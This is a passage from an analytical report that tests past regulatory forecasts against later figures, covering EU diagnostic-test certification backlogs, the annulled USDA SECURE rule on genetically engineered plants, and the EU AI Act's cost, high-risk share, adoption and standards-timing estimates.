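By February 2026 makers had submitted 1,191 applications for class D tests, and notified bodies had issued 722 certificates, 256 of them in the previous twelve months. At that pace the remaining 469 would take 1.8 years, until the last days of December 2027, when the deadline falls, leaving no spare time. This estimate could be off by months in either direction, because some makers will withdraw and others will apply with new tests. Figures from Team-NB (2026), the association of notified bodies, are more encouraging. Among its members, class D applications grew by 30% in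 2025 and certificates by 62%.

Classes C and B are harder to judge because most of their applications came, or will come, after the survey. Makers had until May 2026 to apply for class C tests and until May 2027 for class B tests.

### Slow implementation or a bad forecast

When the Commission proposed the first postponement in October 2021, it cited both the pandemic and the shortage of notified bodies. One could therefore argue that the 2012 forecast was reasonable but that the pandemic and slow implementation made it wrong.

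The pandemic explains only part of the delay. Travel restrictions made it hard to inspect factories and notified bodies on site, and many makers and laboratories were busy with COVID-19 tests. But the pandemic reached Europe in early 2020, almost three years into the transition. Under the 2012 plan, the authorisation of notified bodies should have been nearly complete by then, but only a handful had been authorised for diagnostic tests. The pandemic also can't explain why lawmakers needed a second postponement in 2024, or why certificates still took more than a year in 2026.

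There is better evidence that makers were slow. Eight months before the original deadline they had submitted only 512 applications. In February 2026 only five of the 19 notified bodies reported that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Makers seem to respond mainly to deadlines. They submitted 688 applications between February and June 2025, the most in any period between surveys, and the deadline to apply for class D tests fell in May. By 2026 notified bodies hardly ever refused applications for lack of staff, giving that reason once out of 20.

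Makers could hardly have applied in large numbers to six bodies in 2021, though, and a small firm had little reason to hurry while the rules for authorising its certifier were still being put into practice. The effects of limited capacity and few applications are hard to separate before 2023. After that, the number of bodies almost doubled and each kept issuing about 50 certificates a year. That would happen if capacity were the limit, but also if makers sent each new body a similar number of files.

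Lawmakers also made the plan stricter in places, and the law that officials had hoped for by the end of 2013 took until 2017. Officials had rejected a rule that independent laboratories must test every batch of a high-risk product before sale. They estimated that it would cost €18 million to €260 million a year more than tests by the maker, and they had seen no strong evidence that it would catch many bad batches. Lawmakers nevertheless gave EU reference laboratories the job of testing batches of class D products. These laboratories began work only in October 2024. By February 2026 they were routinely testing batches for 193 of the 767 certified products in their fields, according to the five notified bodies that reported figures. It would be unfair to blame the 2012 forecast for this delay.

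The rest of the reply is weaker, because officials proposing a date had to predict how quickly authorities would approve notified bodies and how quickly makers would apply. They assumed that approval would take three years and wrote down no assumption about applications. Even if everyone had kept to that plan and notified bodies had sampled only one class C file in five, each body would have needed to work at more than twice the pace that bodies later achieved. Slow implementation therefore worsened a shortage that the plan would have produced anyway. The same kind of assumption matters for the AI Act, which also relies on notified bodies and standards.

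### Tests that left the market

Makers stop selling a test if they can't get a certificate for it or don't think it is worth the cost. Officials expected this and partly wanted it, and listed the disappearance of unreliable genetic tests among the signs of success. But they had no forecast of how many tests would be withdrawn, and in 2012 the EU had no central database of the devices on sale. The database meant to fill this gap came years late, so there is no reliable starting figure for counting withdrawals and no way to tell whether the withdrawn tests were the unreliable ones.

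The indirect evidence comes mostly from surveys of companies. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product range, according to *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. That study covers devices in general, which have their own regulation with similar problems. The industry association MedTech Europe (2025) found that fewer of the companies it surveyed chose Europe for the first launch of a product than under the old directives. Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to answer this way, but a wait of more than a year is also a sensible reason to launch elsewhere first.

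### The proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules for both medical devices and diagnostic tests. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the main changes would relax the classification of certain products, create a special route for breakthrough products, make the timetables of notified bodies more predictable and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing makers' certificates. Trevino complains that the debate has been almost entirely about medical devices, although the provisions on diagnostic tests have the same legal force.

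Ending fixed renewals would affect the queue most. In 2012 officials expected a renewal to cost 60% as much as the first certificate. Bodies already spend part of their time on certificates they have issued before. Only 565 of the 1,040 quality-system certificates issued by February 2026 were first-time ones. Without the change, certificates from 2022 and 2023 would come up for renewal in 2027 and 2028, when the bodies must also finish classes D and C.

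The proposal is not yet law. Industry broadly supports the changes for diagnostic tests but wants some to go further (RAPS, *Euro Roundup*). The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. Until they do, the dates set in 2024 still apply, including the class D deadline, which is about a year away.

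## US rules on genetically engineered plants: forecasts and a court's verdict

In 2020 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) loosened its rules on genetically engineered plants. Its SECURE rule exempted plants whose genetic changes a breeder could have made by conventional methods. Officials forecast that the rule as a whole would save developers about $8.3 million a year. A federal court annulled the rule in December 2024 for reasons unrelated to the savings.

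### The plant pest test

Three US agencies regulate engineered crops. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with food safety, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with pesticides, and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) with threats to other plants.

Under APHIS's first rules, from 1987, an engineered plant needed clearance if its developer had used a plant pest, meaning an organism that can injure plants or make them sick. This covered most early products, because the usual technique relied on genetic material from a plant pest. The developer needed a permit to plant the crop outdoors or move it between states, though for some crops a notification was enough. To free a plant from the rules, the developer had to file a petition with extensive data. Developers who had not used a plant pest could write to APHIS through its "Am I Regulated" process and receive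 a letter saying that the rules did not apply.

By 2020 APHIS considered this test outdated. Its reviews had shown that engineering a crop with a plant pest did not make the crop a pest. Newer techniques such as genome editing, which changes DNA at a chosen spot, needed no plant pest, so a risky plant could escape the rules. According to *Order re Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), APHIS had been trying to revise the rules since 2004. It withdrew a 2008 proposal that had drawn more than 88,000 comments, then withdrew another in 2017, ten months after proposing it.

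### What the SECURE rule exempted

The final rule, APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2020), exempted three kinds of change: deleting DNA, replacing a single DNA "letter", and adding a gene that exists in the plant's own species or in a species that breeders can cross with it. The rule would exempt a tomato in which a developer had switched off one gene by deleting part of it, but not corn with an insecticide gene from a bacterium.

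Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant was exempt and could ask APHIS to confirm it, but did not have to, according to APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations*. For other plants, they could request a regulatory status review, in which APHIS judged whether the new trait made the plant more likely to be a pest. If it did not, the rules did not apply to that plant or to later plants with the same combination of species, trait and biological mechanism. Developers could also skip the review and apply for a permit.

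APHIS based the exemptions on three scientific claims. First, conventionally bred plants have a long record of safe use. Second, conventional breeding can produce the same kinds of change, since breeders already use radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations. Third, there is no evidence that genetic engineering in itself creates a pest risk. APHIS concluded that an exempt plant would be no riskier than conventionally bred plants, which these rules had never covered.

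### How officials reached $8.3 million

APHIS processed an average of just under five petitions a year between 1992 and September 2019. From this, it assumed that under the new rule developers would produce between five and ten new plants a year without APHIS permits. The upper figure was double the average, to allow for the innovation that officials expected the rule to encourage. The summary of the economic analysis in the final rule does not divide these plants into exempt and reviewed ones or forecast the number of permits.

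APHIS estimated the saving on each plant from a study of private developers' costs. The average saving was about $3.6 million if APHIS was the only regulator, but $744,000 if the EPA or FDA was also involved, presumably because the developer still had to produce data for them. APHIS assumed that it would be the only regulator for one plant in five.

| Yearly saving, $ million | 5 new plants | 10 new plants |
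|---|---|---|
| Plants under APHIS alone | 3.6 (1 plant) | 7.1 (2 plants) |
| Plants also under the EPA or FDA | 3.0 (4 plants) | 6.0 (8 plants) |
| Total before new costs | 6.5 | 13.1 |

Officials had to subtract the new costs from the midpoint, $9.8 million. Record-keeping would cost $1.07 million a year. About 1,250 organisations would each spend 24 hours reading the rule, at a total one-time cost of $1.5 million. Fewer than one plant a year would come under regulation for the first time, at a cost of between $13,000 and $671,000. Subtracting the record-keeping cost, 7% a year on the one-time cost and the midpoint of the last range from $9.8 million gives the published $8.3 million.

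The assumption that one plant in five would be under APHIS alone had a large effect on the estimated saving. In the low scenario, that one plant accounts for 55% of the saving. With two such plants out of five, the saving before new costs would have been $9.4 million instead of $6.5 million.

### Ninety-nine exempt plants

The best available count of exemptions comes from a court filing, which put the number of newly exempt plants at "at least 99", according to the District Court. Exemptions began in August 2020, so this is about 23 a year. The forecast was five to ten a year, which gives a score between 0.22 and 0.43, a large underestimate. The true number of plants freed from the rules was higher, because some developers may never have asked for confirmation and others went through reviews. Seed World describes four plants that passed review, including a sugar beet that tolerates herbicide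 and a soybean that contains meat protein. The court's order gives no total for reviews.

This score is probably unfair to APHIS, however. The agency based its forecast on the number of petitions, which developers usually filed for plants they hoped to sell. Confirming an exemption takes far less data, so developers can do it early, for plants that may never be sold. Some of the 99 plants might also have avoided regulation under the old rules through an "Am I Regulated" letter, which the petition count excludes.

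The same problem affects the savings. If every exempt plant had saved its developer the forecast average of $1.3 million, the total would have been about $30 million a year, more than twice the high forecast. If most developers would otherwise have sent only a letter, they saved very little. Nobody seems to have measured which is closer to the truth. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (May 2026), USDA was still asking developers what it had cost them to comply with the SECURE rule. Yet an APHIS fact sheet from around the time of the rule's launch had already listed the forecast of "over $8 million in annual cost savings" among the agency's achievements.

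Officials had also calculated the saving as if the rule would last forever, but it lasted about four years and three months. Even if their yearly figure was exactly right, the value of the saving over that period, at the 7% discount rate they used, was only about a quarter of what their analysis implied.

### Why the court annulled the rule

Farming, food safety and environmental organisations sued in 2021. On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato ruled that APHIS had acted arbitrarily in two respects.

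The first concerned weeds. In 2000 Congress widened APHIS's power over noxious weeds, which are plants that can harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment. USDA's own auditors recommended in 2005 and again in 2015 that APHIS use this power in its rules on engineered plants. In 2017 APHIS gave two reasons why its existing weed rules were not enough. The rules list groups of plants, such as a species, so they cover an engineered plant only if its ordinary relatives are also listed. Developers were also starting to engineer plants that were already weedy. But in 2020 APHIS left the weed rules unchanged, saying that they had "functioned well over the years". The District Court held that the law did not require APHIS to add weeds to the rule on engineered plants, but that APHIS had to explain why the problems it described in 2017 no longer concerned it.

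The second was the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could produce. APHIS had relied on a 1989 report by the National Research Council, which called the risks of conventional breeding "manageable by accepted standards". But in 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that it was "not scientifically justified" to assume that all conventionally bred crops have acceptable risks. APHIS had the 2002 report in its files but did not mention this conclusion in the rule.

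APHIS won on several other points. The plaintiffs had used the same 2002 report to challenge APHIS's decision to review plants without field-test data. This time APHIS had acknowledged the report's contrary view in the rule and answered it, citing 30 years of its own risk assessments. The judge accepted that answer without deciding which side had the better science.

### An assumption that nobody disproved

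The 2002 report undermines only the first of APHIS's three claims, that conventional breeding is safe enough to serve as a benchmark. It does not show that edited plants are riskier than conventional ones, and APHIS pointed out that the same report had found no new categories of risk in genetic engineering. APHIS also argued that its rules had always been meant to prevent risks greater than those of ordinary crops. This seems reasonable, since it would be odd to regulate an edited plant but not an identical plant bred conventionally. But if conventional crops are themselves too risky, matching their risk is a poor reason for an exemption, and APHIS had to address that objection when it wrote the rule.

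The judgment is therefore weak evidence about whether the assumption was true. The judge had to rule on the evidence APHIS had in 2020 and could not consider what happened to the exempt plants afterwards. The order cites no exempt plant that became a pest or weed, and the judge left APHIS free to reach the same conclusion with better reasons. By contrast, EU judges annulled the Data Retention Directive because of what it required, and a better explanation could not have fixed that.

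Events did not confirm the assumption either. APHIS had also forecast that the rule would bring "no decrease in the level of protection" against plant pests. The rule did not require developers of exempt plants to report to the agency, so APHIS had little means of checking this forecast. The forecast of five to ten plants a year can at least be compared with a count, though the count is a poor match.

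Better data, such as measured savings, might have helped APHIS in court. Before annulling a rule, American judges weigh the seriousness of the agency's errors against the disruption that annulment would cause. APHIS offered only general statements about disruption, and two industry associations that had joined the case on its side supplied no evidence either. The District Court found that it could only speculate about the harm. APHIS also failed to explain how the court could annul only the faulty parts, so the court annulled the whole rule. Less than three weeks earlier, the agency had published a notice extending the list of exempt changes.

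### Back to the old rules

The annulment applied only from the day of the order. The judge considered it too late to undo the earlier exemptions, and APHIS confirmed that exemption letters, completed reviews and active permits from before that date remained valid, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. For new plants, APHIS resumed issuing permits and "Am I Regulated" letters under the rules as they stood in 2019. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that those rules were still in force.

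The restored old rules do not solve the problem with weeds, because they apply only when a developer has used a plant pest or APHIS has reason to believe that the plant is one. The SECURE rule exempted some engineered plants but covered the rest regardless of method. A developer who adds a hardy trait from an unrelated species to a weedy grass, without using a plant pest, may now need no review, although the SECURE rule would have required a review or a permit.

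In its May 2026 request, USDA again stated that decades of experience had revealed no distinct risks from engineered plants. It asked the public whether such plants differ materially from conventional ones in pest risk, and what studies would support a difference. None of the request's eight questions mentions noxious weeds. The court had instead questioned whether the risks of conventional crops are acceptable.

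OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, received an interim rule from APHIS on 8 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). The rule would exempt plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates, as well as products that USDA has previously reviewed and cleared. It would also lift permit requirements for some organisms that laboratories commonly use.

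APHIS was still using the old petition process in November. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a petition from the seed company Pioneer for corn that makes a protein against certain caterpillars. In a draft assessment, APHIS found the corn unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the unmodified variety. Under the interim rule, such corn would probably need no petition to APHIS, because the EPA regulates plants that produce pesticides.

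## The EU AI Act: forecasts of scope, cost, adoption and readiness

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Officials forecast the cost of its main duties, but these will apply only from December 2027, so nobody can measure that cost yet. Officials also forecast how many firms would soon be using AI and when technical standards would be ready. The dates they gave have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

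The Act regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, or in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most other systems face few or no new duties. In 2021 officials compared this plan with several alternatives, including a voluntary label and a law imposing the same requirements on all AI.

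### The cost of one system

The Commission hired a think tank and two consultancies to estimate the cost of the proposed requirements. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used the Standard Cost Model, with the price of a typical AI system as an input. Companies that build AI to order advertised prices of $100,000 to $300,000 on their websites, so the study assumed a price of $200,000, or €170,000.

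They then listed what a company would have to do under each of five planned requirements and estimated that this would take 343 hours of work a year. At €32 an hour, this came to €10,977. They added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for extra data. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment uses these figures but counts only three of the five requirements:

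| Requirement | Contractors' estimate | Counted by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable training data | €2,763 | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | – |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | – |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 |

Officials left out the cost of robustness and accuracy because a company has to make sure its product works anyway. This is reasonable for basic testing, but the €10,733 also covers outside security testers, trials in real-world conditions and tests with inputs designed to fool the system. A company that sells CV-sorting software might well skip some of these if the law didn't require them.

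Officials left human oversight out of the total cost because the user of a system usually pays for it, for example when an employer has someone check the software's rejections of job applicants. They estimated that oversight would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year per system but never multiplied this by the number of systems. Elsewhere in the impact assessment, they argue that it makes no economic difference whether a duty falls on the maker or the user, because makers pass on their costs. This implies that the total should include oversight even when the user pays for it.

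Officials rounded the remaining €10,780 to "around €10,000". They expected companies to do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

That reduction is about the same size as the contractors' own. Renda and colleagues estimated a business-as-usual factor of 36% for 2025, which lowered their cost by €10,648 to €18,629 per system. But their factor covered all five requirements, while officials had left out robustness and accuracy. That omission had already subtracted €10,733, slightly more than the contractors' whole business-as-usual reduction. Officials then took a third off the rest, which comes close to subtracting the same thing twice. With a single subtraction, the cost to the maker would have been €10,780 per system.

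The 36% figure was based mostly on assumptions. The contractors assumed that no company could avoid more than half of the cost. They gave the IT industry this full discount because it uses the most data, and gave other industries smaller discounts in proportion to their data use. They then assumed that most industries would narrow the gap with IT by 2025.

Most experts at the contractors' workshop considered €32 an hour too low for AI specialists. The €10,780 estimate consists entirely of wages, so it would rise in proportion to the hourly rate. At €50 an hour, the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 would become €9,400 to €10,900.

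The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) had rejected a first draft in December 2020, partly because it did not show how large the costs would be for the regulated systems. The Board approved the second draft in March 2021 but complained that officials had not clearly justified their cost levels or given sources. It asked them to explain where and why they deviated from the study. The cost section of the published version attributes its estimates to the study but includes neither the €29,277 nor the €18,629 figure.

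### From one system to the whole market

To get a total, the contractors divided the forecast value of the EU's AI market by €170,000. The higher of their two forecasts for 2025, €66 billion, gives about 390,000 units. They assumed that 10% of these would be high-risk and multiplied that number by €18,629 to get €726 million.

Officials put the compliance cost at "4-5%" of a system's value and applied this to a market of €65 billion, which gave a maximum of about €3 billion. They then assumed that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk and published a cost range of €100 million to €500 million.

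The first percentage is slightly wrong, since €6,000 to €7,000 is 3.5% to 4.1% of €170,000. The error is harmless because the corrected range, €115 million to €400 million, lies within the published one.

| For 2025 | Contractors | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per system after business as usual | €18,629 | €6,000–7,000 |
| Size of the EU market | €66 billion | €65 billion |
| High-risk share | 10% | 5–15% |
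| Cost of meeting the requirements | €726 million | €100–500 million |
| Cost of outside checks | €727 million | About €100 million |

Officials had better grounds for their lower figure for outside checks. The contractors assumed that a notified body would examine every high-risk system, but the Commission planned to require this only for systems in certain regulated products and those that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The makers of most systems in listed uses would check their own work. The final Act broadly keeps this division.

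Both calculations assume that compliance costs grow in proportion to sales. If a company sells the same recruitment tool to 1,000 employers for €17,000 each, its €17 million in sales counts as 100 units. The model therefore includes the cost of 100 sets of paperwork, although the company would mostly need to document its training data only once. The contractors accepted this simplification because they expected more valuable systems to be more complex. It is reasonable for software built to order, but it probably overstates the cost for products with many customers, and so offsets some of the costs that officials left out.

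The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* raised a broader objection, that the EU study had calculated only compliance costs and so left out effects such as higher consumer prices or a particular burden on smaller firms.

Neither total can be checked for accuracy, because both are forecasts for 2025, when companies did not yet have to meet any of the high-risk requirements.

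### The quality management dispute

The largest cost in the contractors' study appears in neither total. A quality management system is a set of written procedures by which a company controls how it develops, tests and updates its products. Renda and colleagues estimated what one would cost a firm with 100 employees:

| | Firm with no system | Firm that upgrades its system |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost, including the first product | €193,000–330,000 | €118,000–175,000 |
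| Each year | €71,400 | €71,400 |

Most of these figures came from one expert on medical software at Philips. Six of the 11 people who gave feedback at the workshop considered them the most realistic estimates.

The contractors left these costs out of their total by assuming that a notified body would examine each AI system individually, for €16,800 to €23,000. But the contractors also reported that notified bodies for medical devices rarely, if ever, examine software this way, because these bodies lack the expertise and fear liability for defects they miss.

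Officials assumed that companies needing an outside check already had a quality management system, so they estimated only the cost of the audits, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day. They also expected makers that check their own AI systems to have robust quality management, but did not estimate the cost of setting it up.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, pointed to this gap and asked for a substitute assessment. Voss (2022) calculated that the quality management system would cut the profit of an average smaller firm, with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, by 40%. This implies a cost of about €400,000, which matches the study's most expensive case, the first-year cost for a firm with 100 employees, a complex product and no existing system. In later years the cost would be €71,400, or 7% of the same profit.

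Voss's firm was not average, however. The impact assessment puts the value added by an average small or medium-sized firm at €174,000 a year, so such a firm could not earn a profit of €1 million. The study's figures look even worse for a firm of that size, because the contractors treated about half of the set-up cost, and all of the yearly cost, as the same for every firm. By their formula, even a firm with almost no staff would pay €167,000 to €236,000 in the first year, about as much as the average firm's entire value added. But €62,400 of this is the wage of a full-time employee to look after the system, and a company of four people would be unlikely to hire one. The final Act also lets firms with fewer than ten employees meet parts of the requirement in a simplified way.

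Voss also complained that the Commission had made the same mistake with the GDPR by counting only savings and no compliance costs. That is only partly right, because officials in 2012 did count some of the new paperwork.

Nobody estimated how many firms would need a new quality management system, so nobody can correct the total. Just 1,000 such firms would pay about €260 million at the middle of the contractors' range, roughly as much as the Commission's whole estimate for the requirements, assuming a high-risk share of 10%.

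### How many systems are high-risk

Officials estimated that 5% to 15% of AI uses would be high-risk because they expected such uses to be exceptional. Officials could not count these uses because lawmakers had not yet decided which ones to list. Renda and colleagues said the true share was unknown and would depend partly on the law itself, since some companies would avoid regulated uses. Voss also disputed the 10% estimate by Renda and colleagues.

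In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, assessed 106 AI systems that companies use in areas such as hiring and customer service. It judged 18% to be high-risk and could not decide on another 40%, so between 18% and 58% of the sample was high-risk. The contractors' forecast of 10% scores 0.56 at best, an underestimate. The top of the Commission's range scores 0.83 against the 18% figure, which is within the tolerance band. But the sample was not random, and appliedAI worked from drafts of the law. Lawmakers later exempted some systems in the listed high-risk uses, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

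The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) is a larger count, covering 628 German AI startups. The researchers could classify 559 of them and found 25.4% to be high-risk. That share is above the Commission's range, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers classified only each startup's riskiest use, so a company with one high-risk product and nine harmless ones counts as high-risk.

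If every startup had three systems and 10% of all systems were high-risk, spread at random, 27% of startups would have at least one high-risk system. The 25.4% is therefore compatible with 10% of systems being high-risk, but also with 25% if most startups had a single system. The Commission's forecast depends instead on the high-risk share of spending, because officials multiplied that share by the value of the market. A few expensive medical systems could raise it while barely adding to the number of systems.

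The table shows how the forecast for 2025 changes with the high-risk share and the cost per system, using the higher market forecast:

| High-risk share | €6,500 per system (Commission) | €18,629 (contractors) | €29,277 (no business as usual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €127 million | €363 million | €571 million |
| 10% | €253 million | €726 million | €1,141 million |
| 15% | €380 million | €1,089 million | €1,712 million |
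| 18% | €456 million | €1,307 million | €2,054 million |
| 25.4% | €643 million | €1,844 million | €2,898 million |

If the Commission's unit cost is right, the total cost stays within its published range even with a high-risk share of 18%. Raising the share from 15% to 25.4% increases the total by 70%, while using the contractors' unit cost instead of the Commission's nearly triples it. The choice of which requirements to count therefore mattered more than the high-risk share.

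Neither error would have changed how the Commission's plan ranked against the law covering all AI. A higher unit cost raises the cost of both by the same proportion, and at a high-risk share of 25% the Commission's plan would still cost a quarter as much as the broader law. The comparison with doing nothing is less certain, because officials did not estimate the benefits in euros.

Better counts may come later, because makers of most systems in the uses the Act lists as high-risk will have to register them in an EU database. The database will give the number of registered systems but not their share of all AI systems, because makers of other systems don't have to register them. The list can also change, since the Commission must review it every year.

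### The forecast that half of firms would use AI

Officials cited adoption figures to show that the problem was urgent. In an Ipsos survey of 9,640 companies in 30 European countries, 42% said they used at least one AI technology and another 18% planned to do so within two years. The impact assessment concluded that more than half of EU businesses would probably be using AI within two years, that is, by 2023 at the latest.

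Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has published much lower figures:

| | Share of EU firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Ipsos survey quoted in 2021 | 42% |
| Forecast for about 2023 | Over 50% |
| Eurostat, 2021 | 7.7% |
| Eurostat, 2023 | 8.0% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | 20.0% |

Against Eurostat's figure for 2023, the forecast scores at least 6.3, a huge overestimate. Even two years later it would score 2.5.

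Most of this gap comes from the definition of AI. The Ipsos survey asked about purposes, such as optimising processes or equipment, detecting anomalies, and forecasting or setting prices. A company can do all of these with ordinary statistics or fixed rules, and the impact assessment counted rule-based software as AI. Eurostat asks firms with at least ten employees about particular technologies, such as machine learning, speech recognition and software that generates language. The two surveys' results therefore differed more than fivefold before anyone could test the forecast.

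The change over time is a fairer test. If every company in the Ipsos survey had carried out its plans, the share using AI would have grown by 43% in two years. On Eurostat's definition, it grew by only 4% between 2021 and 2023 and then by 150% in the next two years, so companies' plans were a poor guide to both periods. Much of the later growth probably came from tools built on general-purpose AI models, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

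The mistake had little effect on the cost forecast, because the contractors used adoption rates only to divide the total between industries. But it made AI look much more widespread than it was under the EU statisticians' definition, and officials cited no other figure for the share of EU firms using AI.

### The market and its supervisors

The cost forecast depended on the size of the market. The contractors took worldwide forecasts from two commercial research firms, Grand View Research and Allied Market Research, and assumed the EU would account for 22%, Europe's share of AI software sales in 2019. This gave EU market estimates of €66 billion and €32 billion for 2025.

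The two firms' estimates of the market at the time differed just as widely. On the same assumption, one put the EU market in 2020 at €10.7 billion and the other put it at €3.5 billion. IDC, a third firm quoted in the impact assessment, expected worldwide sales to pass $300 billion by 2024, while Allied Market Research's figures imply about $109 billion for that year.

Later figures cannot show which forecast was right, because estimates differ this widely even for a year that was already over. Research firms define AI differently, and some include chips and consulting. There is no official measurement to check the forecasts against. The contractors considered the higher forecast more likely, and officials used it alone to calculate the total cost estimate. Using the lower forecast would have made that estimate about half as large.

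Officials also warned that forecasts assuming no regulation might be too high, because people could turn against AI. They cited a forecast from early 2020 that facial recognition sales would grow by 14.5% a year. A few months later, amid complaints of discrimination, IBM stopped selling such systems, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The warning supports the case for regulation, but it also gives reason to doubt the €65 billion on which the cost estimate rests.

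Officials expected supervision to require one to 25 full-time posts in each member state, or 27 to 675 across all member states, plus ten at EU level. The draft seen by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had five EU-level posts. According to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2021), the budget published with the proposal gave the responsible Commission department €0.76 million a year for staff. That would pay for about five officials at €150,000 each.

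The officials' forecast of national staffing was low compared with the figures they cited in a footnote for data protection authorities, which usually had 20 to 60 employees in small states and 150 to 250 in big ones. Officials expected AI supervisors to build on existing authorities, which explains part of the difference. Member states must now report to the Commission every two years on their supervisors' staff and funding, but there seems to be no published EU total, so outsiders cannot check the forecast range.

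At EU level, the forecast of ten staff already looks far too low. When the Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the 140 were to work on research programmes or on general-purpose AI models, for which lawmakers added rules later. A fair comparison would count only the staff who work on high-risk systems, but the Commission's plan did not give that number separately.

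### Standards that came too late

The clearest error concerned harmonised standards. The Act sets broad requirements, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, and leaves it to technical standards to spell out how a company can show this.

In April 2021 officials assumed that "a large set" of these standards could be ready within three to four years, between April 2024 and April 2025, which was about when they expected the law to start applying. Their reasons were that work on AI standards had already begun and some basic standards existed. The experts interviewed by Renda and colleagues were less confident, saying that every standards organisation had started on AI but that the whole process would take several years. The contractors also wrote that there were no widely accepted standards for AI systems.

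The Commission did not formally ask CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations responsible, to write the standards until May 2023, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards were still unfinished in November 2025, seven months after the latest date forecast.

The law was also late. According to the European Commission, its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. August 2026 was 16 months after the latest date officials had expected for the standards, so the forecast for the standards failed even with more slack than officials had planned.

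Lawmakers share the blame because they kept changing the requirements until 2024, and drafters could not finish a standard until the text was final. But officials knew in 2021 that Parliament and the Council would amend the proposal. Their timetable depended on the standards organisations being able to do most of the drafting while the law was still changing.

Standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied without them, but at a higher cost, because each would have had to work out for itself what the law required. The impact assessment had relied on standards to spare smaller firms this work. Under its plan, makers of remote biometric identification systems could also check their own products only if they followed harmonised standards. Without such standards, all of these makers would have needed a notified body, and the slow start of the rules on diagnostic tests had shown that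 notified bodies can be scarce.

On 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission had confirmed that enough existed, companies would have had six months to comply for listed uses and twelve for regulated products. Without that confirmation, the rules would have applied from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

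Under this plan, nobody would have needed to predict when the standards would be ready, except to set the final dates. But companies would have learned their deadline only six or twelve months ahead, and the Commission, which had proposed the law, would have decided when that period began.

Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. They failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in early May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, the latest dates the Commission's proposal would have allowed. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says lawmakers gave this part of the package the highest priority because the old date was so close.

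The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Without it, the rules for listed uses would have applied on 2 August. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the first of the new dates applies to systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and the second applies to AI in regulated products.

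According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies standards, official specifications and guidelines before the requirements start. The new dates therefore depend on the same kind of prediction as the old ones, that standards will be ready in time. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up their work and aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. If they succeed, companies will have about a year to apply them before December 2027. If they are late again, the rules will still start on the fixed date, and makers of remote biometric identification systems will have to find a notified body.

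## General-purpose AI: rules added after the impact assessment

The European Commission published cost and scope forecasts with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. They do not cover the rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because the Commission proposed no specific duties for these companies and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. These rules have applied since August 2025, more than two years ahead of the first high-risk rules, which the Commission did assess.

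### A law built on intended use

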